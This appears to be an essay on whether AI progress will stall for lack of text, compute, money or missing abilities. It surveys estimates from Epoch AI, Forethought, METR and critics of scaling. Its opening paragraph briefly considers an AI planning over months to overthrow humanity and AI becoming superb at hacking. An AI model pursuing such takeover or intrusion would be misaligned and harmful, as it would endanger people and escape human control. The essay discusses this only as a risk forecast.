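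This weakness supports the case for a technical plateau more than any other weakness in the substitutes for human text. An AI trying to overthrow humanity would need to plan for months in a world that gives slow and ambiguous feedback, and developers can't train it for this by running and scoring a million practice takeovers. But other dangerous skills are easy to check. For example, a program can check immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded. A shortage of human text could therefore leave AI superb at hacking but mediocre at strategy. Poor strategy would matter less when people misuse AI, because they can supply the strategy themselves.

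### Other media, private messages and data from use

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion, which they thought was too little to prevent a shortage. A single frame of video also usually conveys less meaning than a paragraph. Scientific instruments produce far more data, including genetic sequences, but it isn't clear how much this data would teach a model about other subjects.

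Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens that search engines can't reach. Rival companies own different parts of this text, and using it would violate people's privacy on a huge scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even if one company could use all of it, this would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more is possible but expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

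The more people use AI, the more data their use generates. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or roughly 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than DeepSeek-V4's whole training set. Most of this is the models' own writing, which causes problems when models are trained on it. The valuable data comes from outside the models, for example when a user corrects an answer or a program fails to run and returns an error message. Models could also learn from experiments in the physical world, and Villalobos and colleagues think they will probably have to in order to surpass human knowledge of that world. But experiments take time, and many are expensive.

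### Learning more from less

The remaining way round the limit is to train models with less text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how well a model could perform with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. The best recipe combined repeated reading, larger models, stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages a model from memorising its examples) and ensembling (training several models separately and combining their predictions). It matched the standard recipe's performance with about a fifth of the text. A single model an eighth of the ensemble's size could then learn from the ensemble and keep 83 per cent of the benefit of ensembling. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's training set. The study's scaling laws predict a similar saving with more text, but nobody has shown this at close to full scale.

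Other model designs may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that when text was scarce, diffusion models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a passage, did better than ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats several such methods as competing ways to use spare compute once the text has run out.

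Human learning shows how much room AI has to improve at learning from less data. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would take in about 660 million words, or 820 million tokens, in their first twenty years. Even compared with this generous estimate, DeepSeek-V4 trained on 40,000 times as much.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because DeepSeek-V4 knows more facts than any twenty-year-old, and people also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out. Still, people born blind learn language and become scientists, so sight can't be essential. The learning biases that children inherit must help, but the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, which is far too small to hold trillions of tokens of experience. Developers might need a long time to find a learning method as good as the human one. But people manage with a tiny fraction of the text that already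 exists, so a shortage of text can't make human-level AI impossible.

### How much could a shortage slow AI down?

Epoch AI made a simple model of the worst case for pretraining, in which text stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens and developers can only make their AI models larger. The gains eventually level off at about the improvement that another hundredfold increase in compute would bring if text were unlimited. That would be a plateau for only one training method, but it could make progress slower, more expensive and more concentrated in skills that a computer can check. It would also favour companies with private data or large archives from before AI text spread across the web.

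But training doesn't use text up, so developers facing a shortage would still have all their existing data, and each improvement in method would let them extract more from it. They would also have a strong reason to look for such improvements, since companies have so far spent far less on data than on compute. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Amodei in 2023 put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10 per cent. They also think developers will probably overcome the shortage. Even if they are wrong about the next ten years, a technical plateau would require that nobody ever learns to train an AI on as little text as a person needs.

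## Will chips, energy or money set the limit?

Developers with enough text still need compute to train on it, and compute takes chips, electricity and money. People who expect AI to stall for lack of compute may mean any of three limits. The laws of physics cap how much calculation a joule of energy can do, engineers may never get near that cap, and investors may stop paying while engineers still have ideas to try.

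### What physics allows

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who published it in 1961. A computer erases a bit when it resets a 0 or 1 without keeping any trace of the old value. Landauer argued that each erasure must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

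Ordinary chips erase bits whenever they calculate. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards about 8 bits, which *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That puts the cap on efficiency at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 reached about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve roughly three-million-fold before reaching the cap. The cap doesn't apply to reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and could in principle recover most of the energy they use, but engineers find them very hard to build.

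### How far ordinary chips can go

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, and its efficiency limit is much closer than Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this limit in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by adding up a chip's two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and even a very lean design switches about 30 transistors for each 4-bit operation.

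"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers for the most efficient chips that standard CMOS technology allows. The paper treats this as equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers, which is 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. The efficiency of such chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the 7.7 doublings needed for a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100, so engineers would reach the limit in the early 2040s. Going further would take a different technology, such as reversible, analog or optical computing.

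Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips were free, the cost of a calculation would therefore fall only elevenfold. If they also ran at the CMOS limit, the cost would fall about 2,200-fold in total, and could fall further only if electricity became cheaper.

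### Moving data between chips

Training a large model takes many thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, asked how large a training run could get before this exchange held it back. Some steps have to happen one after another, and extra chips can't shorten the wait between them. Each layer of a model needs the output of the one before, and training must finish adjusting the parameters after one batch of text before it starts on the next.

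Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including communication between chips. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, so a batch takes at least

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

A three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion such batches, or 8.7 quadrillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 430 trillion parameters. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives a maximum of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 20,000 times the compute reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra. But once runs reached about 10²⁸ FLOP, only ten times the size of Astra's, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data.

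Both thresholds could move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections between chips might allow runs up to 100 times larger. Bigger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, might allow even larger runs, although this may be difficult in practice. In their formula, the maximum size of a run also grows with the square of the time available, so a one-year run could be 16 times the size of a three-month run. Text would probably run short first, because 8.7 quadrillion tokens is 29 times Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of public text.

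### Chips and the brain

The human brain uses about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, we need to know how many FLOP per second would match its performance, and estimates vary widely. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that reproducing the brain's performance by modelling its neurons and their connections would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. Forethought puts a lifetime of human learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also about 10¹⁵ per second over thirty years.

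| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100 chip (16-bit numbers) | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Brain, if worth 10¹³ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, if worth 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, if worth 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Estimated CMOS limit (16-bit numbers) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Landauer's limit (8-bit numbers) | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, the brain is about 36 times as efficient as an H100, and ordinary CMOS chips could overtake it. On the lowest, the H100 is already nearly three times as efficient as the brain. On the highest, the brain is 17 times as efficient as CMOS chips can ever be. Tim Dettmers, now a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, once argued in a forum comment that the brain packs in far more computation than any classical computer ever will, because silicon built that densely would overheat. The estimates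 are too uncertain to settle whether chips can overtake the brain's efficiency, and neurons don't perform floating-point operations.

Developers don't need to match the brain's efficiency, however, if they can afford the extra chips and electricity. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its price and electricity come to about 75 cents an hour over five years. Matching the brain's computation would therefore cost about 75 cents an hour at the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁷, it would cost about $75 an hour, similar to the cost of a skilled worker in a rich country. These figures assume that the chips always run at full speed, which they don't, and that the software is as good as the brain's, which is harder to achieve.

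### How much room is left?

Forethought tried to estimate how far AI could improve before it reached physical limits of every kind. It measured this improvement in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra hardware, so software that needs half the compute for the same result counts as a doubling of hardware.

Forethought estimated that better chips could multiply effective compute by about 200 with present technology and by about a million near Landauer's limit. Making more chips could multiply it by about 100,000. AI chips used only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that share might rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, and capturing all the sun's output would multiply it by another billion.

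The largest estimate, a factor of 10¹² from software, is also the least certain. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning, and inferred that software could improve at least that much. It then multiplied this by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because training could use better data and algorithms than the brain does. If GPT-6 Astra took only about 10²⁷ FLOP, the first factor falls to 1,000 and the middle estimate falls from 10¹² to about 10¹⁰. The second factor is largely guesswork, and Forethought describes the whole analysis as a rough research note.

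A plateau would be hard to defend even if software never improved again, nobody built new sources of energy and chips stopped at the CMOS limit. Efficiency could still rise 200-fold and AI's share of electricity 100-fold, which together would allow a 20,000-fold increase in computation.

### "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

Dettmers thinks that hardware has almost no useful room left. He is an expert on making large models run on modest hardware, and he set out his case in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers argues roughly as follows:

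1. A computer has to move information as well as calculate with it. As transistors shrink, calculation gets cheaper, but moving data becomes relatively more expensive.
2. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, already balances the two about as well as physics permits.
3. In any field, steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources.
4. For years, better chips supplied that growth at little extra cost. But performance per dollar levelled off around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as shorter number formats.
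5. Engineers have now used up those features, and gains from connecting chips more efficiently will run out in 2026 or 2027.
6. Further scaling will therefore cost exponentially more, and will become physically infeasible within a year or two.
7. A superintelligence would face the same limits, so it could not keep improving itself without bound.

Moving data does use far more energy than calculating with it. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from memory uses about 5, so fetching a whole 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Chips reduce the number of fetches by using each number many times. The CMOS limit is still probably optimistic, because Ho and colleagues mainly counted the short wires inside the calculating units. Much of their 207-fold improvement may be out of reach for real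 AI work.

There is also good evidence that many of the gains were one-off. According to TechPowerUp, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed only 2.5-fold of a 1,000-fold gain over a decade to smaller transistors. Part of the rest came from using shorter number formats, which can't go below one bit. But these figures also count against Dettmers. Engineers found a 400-fold improvement elsewhere after the gains from smaller transistors had nearly run out, and his fifth step requires that they won't find more like it.

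Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that developers badly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. When the two men debated in January, Fu added that today's models are "lagging indicators" of the newest hardware, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Developers need time to build a cluster and train a model on it, so a new model may be a poor guide to what the latest chips can do.

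Events in 2026 don't fit Dettmers's timetable well. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before, and newer chips could run many more agents than older ones. But his deadline of one or two years hasn't fully passed. Much of the gain in the number of agents may also come from better connections between chips, which he expected to keep helping for a while.

Even if he is right about chips, his conclusion is too strong. If steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, it slows when resources grow slowly, but it doesn't stop at any particular level. The last step of his argument rules out unlimited self-improvement, but an AI could be dangerous without it. He also defines AGI to include physical work, where he expects little progress because data on the physical world is so expensive to collect. His example of a task robots can't do is sewing sleeves onto a T-shirt, but an AI could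 help a terrorist group design a virus without being able to do physical tasks.

### How fast the supply is growing

The world's supply of computing power is still growing quickly, though more slowly than it was. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for NVIDIA's H100 chips, it grew about sixfold. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only have reflected a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

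Manufacturers can't expand every part of chip production at the same speed. According to Epoch AI, the main shortages in 2025 were of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Manufacturers had enough of the processors themselves.

Electricity is another constraint. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a list by Epoch AI, ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which implies that the record for power capacity will grow about 1.7-fold a year. If chips also became 1.3 times as efficient each year, the record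 for computing capacity would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the computing record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The growth of single sites may therefore be about to slow, unless someone starts building a bigger one soon.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing. That is 200 times GPT-6 Astra's reported compute, so the largest runs would have to grow nearly fourfold a year to reach it. If they grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 and the forecast level in 2032.

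A leading company can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while new capacity installed worldwide grew 2.7-fold. But no company's share can exceed 100 per cent, and serving customers uses the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

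Reinforcement learning has had a similar temporary advantage. It began with a small share of each company's compute, so developers could increase that share very rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two more years. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as a company's total compute, unless the company takes compute from other uses.

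### The bill

Money is likely to slow growth before physics does. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold a year and in OpenAI's at threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold, it would reach $160 billion in 2027, $10 trillion in 2030 and more than $160 trillion in 2032, exceeding the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion. At threefold a year, it would pass that level in 2034. Growth at these rates has to end within a decade, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster than it ever has.

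The strain may appear much sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that, in the third quarter of that year, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building, so they depend more on lenders and shareholders who expect a return.

If spending levelled off, each year's budget would buy more compute only because chips improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Their hardware costs doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the results. Performance per dollar therefore rose only about 1.25-fold a year, and most of the growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in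 the largest training runs has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020.

| Source of growth | Growth in compute a year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs since 2020 | 5-fold | 3 years |
| AI chip sales since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 5 years |
| Chip improvement alone, with flat spending | 1.25-fold | 21 years |

The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar result. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, another advance like the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

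Better algorithms would soften the slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the compute needed to develop a model about threefold each year. Small-scale experiments by Patel and Han found a 44-fold reduction between 2019 and 2025, suggesting a slower rate of about 1.9-fold a year. At these rates, when compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms and data provide between 28 and 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

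If spending levelled off but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold to 3.75-fold a year, compared with 9-fold to 15-fold before. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at 40 to 50 per cent of its former speed. It could be slower, because researchers need compute to test new ideas, or faster if AI took over more of the research.

### Why a slowdown is likelier than a ceiling

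If progress slowed to half its speed, AI would reach the same level in twice the time. A shortage of money limits how fast spending can grow, but a company with a fixed budget can still buy better chips every few years, and it keeps everything its researchers have learned. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A system that no company can afford at first might be cheap a decade later.

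Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons compute growth could fall short: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. None of these is a scientific barrier, and none is likely to last for thousands of years.

Hardware could set a permanent ceiling if dangerous AI needed more computation than people could ever supply. The amount they could supply is very large, even on gloomy assumptions. Suppose chips stop improving at the CMOS limit and nobody ever builds a site larger than New Carlisle. Running for a year at full speed, that one site could perform

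1.037 × 10⁹ watts × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

This is about 10,000 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute and ten million times Forethought's figure for a lifetime of human learning. Delays in moving data might prevent a single training run from using it all. Still, hardware limits would protect humanity only if the best training method anyone ever found needed more compute than this, and every alternative to CMOS and every attempt to build more power stations also failed.

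Energy could also limit how many AI systems can run at once. Carlsmith thought a human-level AI was unlikely to need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. If each one needed that much, it would use 3.4 megawatts even on chips at the CMOS limit. All the electricity the world now generates would run only about a million of them, so the danger from sheer numbers would be much smaller. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second were enough, each would use only 3.4 watts. The brain runs on 20 watts, so if AI needed megawatts, the reason would be the way people build computers, and they would have thousands of years to find a more efficient way.

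## Do present methods lack something that scale cannot supply?

Extra chips and electricity will help only if developers can turn them into the abilities that AI still lacks. Some researchers think that no amount of computing will do this for language models. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns by finding patterns in its training examples.
2. More data and compute let it learn more patterns and apply them more accurately.
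3. Human-level intelligence also requires abilities of a different kind, such as planning, and no collection of patterns adds up to them.
4. So language models will get better at familiar tasks and then stall below the human level, unless someone changes the design.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who expect AI to stop short of some frightening level bear the burden of explaining why the trend would end. The claim that present methods lack something scale cannot supply is one such explanation. It is compatible with years of rising test scores, so one more good result doesn't refute it.

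### From Dreyfus to LeCun

Cappelen and colleagues discuss the version about planning and cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who made the general argument decades before language models. His *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) argued that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a background of common sense that nobody could write down as rules. He concluded that programs that solved easy problems were no closer to general intelligence, just as climbing a tree gets nobody meaningfully closer to reaching the moon. His target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules themselves. In 1967 the program MacHack beat him at chess, after he had been scornful about earlier chess programs.

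In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2017) made the related argument that neural networks lacked two things that let people learn quickly: models of what causes what, and the ability to recombine old ideas into new ones. One well-known network played each of a set of Atari games for about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for about two. The network still did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. Four years later, a program called EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan, had a median score above the human level on 26 Atari games after two hours of play, though it was still poor at Frostbite. Lake and colleagues seem to have been right about what was missing, and other researchers soon supplied some of it.

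The best-known critics of language models are Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist. Marcus set out ten limits of neural networks in *Deep Learning* (2018) and wants to combine such networks with symbolic programs. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions.

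Dreyfus thought symbolic rules were the mistake, Marcus wants to bring them back, and LeCun wants to do without them. These critics agree that something is missing but not on what it is, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Many other researchers shared the doubt in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models, which had appeared only months before. Most importantly, the question was about scaling what already existed,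 so someone who expected AGI in ten years through one new idea could have answered "very unlikely".

### What might be missing

Marcus illustrated the difficulty with unfamiliar cases long before ChatGPT. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A person who saw the same examples would guess the rule "copy the number" and apply it to any number. On this view, a bigger training set leaves fewer cases unfamiliar but doesn't teach the model the rule.

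LeCun's argument about planning uses a simple formula. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model can carry out a long plan despite making errors, because it can run its code, see that it fails and try again. If it couldn't correct errors, and each token had an independent one in a thousand chance of introducing one, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 37 per cent chance of success, and one of 10,000 tokens a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed at least 800,000 tokens to do a day's human work. Under the same assumptions, a model would have to make less than one error per million tokens to have an even chance of finishing a task of that length. Models make mistakes far more often than that and still finish many day-long tasks.

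The evidence is mixed on whether language models learn accurate models of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered position. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a model on records of taxi journeys in New York. It learned to give almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. A model can therefore predict well from an internal map that can fail when conditions change.

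Learning during use is the clearest gap. A company normally fixes a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model can take notes during a task but doesn't get permanently better at a job as a new employee does. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagree about whether this is a fundamental limit. Some cite Byrnes, who believes that developers can't turn a language model into a real continual learner by adding training at the end. Others think the obstacle is mainly commercial, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would lose what that copy had learned whenever the developer released a better version. Learning during use would also be less valuable if it were slow. If a person needs five to ten demonstrations of a task and a machine needs a hundred times as many, someone has to give the machine 500 to 1,000.

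### Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed experiment on these limits came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

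Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, both scored zero. As the reasoning models approached that level, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

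Within days Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said that he wrote it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections are good. First, Apple marked models down for failing some river puzzles that had no solution, since six or more pairs can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Second, Apple asked for every move to appear in the answer. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would need over 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one.

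In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests. Once they removed the impossible river puzzles, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. But models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the output limit can't explain that failure.

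The remaining weakness was that models made mistakes when carrying out long procedures. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues overcame this with a small, cheap model. They split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and had copies of the model vote on each one. The system made no mistakes. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have discovered one. It does show that a system built from many copies of a model can overcome a weakness of the single model.

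### How the predictions fared

If a necessary ability were missing, scores on tests of that ability should stay low while other scores rise. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, was a good candidate for such a test. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the aim and plan. People could solve every game, but leading models scored under 1 per cent. The November scores in the table come from two of Mowshowitz's posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

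Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Anthropic published the latest score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Test | Earlier score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
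| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points depended on the software around the model. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once they knew the format. Even so, a rise from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to plan in unfamiliar situations. The freelance result is weaker evidence, because the best agent still fails most of the projects, but these are long, varied jobs that a computer can't grade.

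Mathematics is a harder test of whether models only recombine what they have read, since nobody has written down the answer to an open problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying huge numbers of cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

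None of this refutes the claim that scale can't supply the missing abilities, because much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, better tools and teams of agents. A critic could call these the new design that was needed. If so, developers have already made that change, and the prediction of a stall no longer applies.

### Do the benchmarks exaggerate?

The sceptics' best current evidence comes from work inside AI companies, and it challenges a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

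The horizon has since grown faster than even well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a newer model had already reached about 12 hours by early March, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

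The writer Ramez Naam thinks these trends badly mislead people about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with new internal data from OpenAI and Google, using an 80 per cent success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

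Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons rather than using METR's measured horizons. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. But errors in the human timings can't explain much of a 33-fold gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a large systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 and the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

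The tasks matter more. METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed were new to the project. An employee who knows the code might finish in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, so an equally difficult task would count as shorter if a company timed its own staff. Real assignments also depend on earlier conversations and on unwritten knowledge of what colleagues want. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when its staff judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

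The 80 per cent requirement can magnify these differences. METR's method assumes a curve of roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of h, and 15 per cent of the tasks at a company are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80 per cent of all tasks, the model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones, which it can do only on tasks of up to 1/25 of h. Its measured 80 per cent horizon has fallen fivefold with no change in its ability. Impossible tasks are among the objections that Naam discusses, and they could account for a good part of the 33-fold gap, though probably not all.

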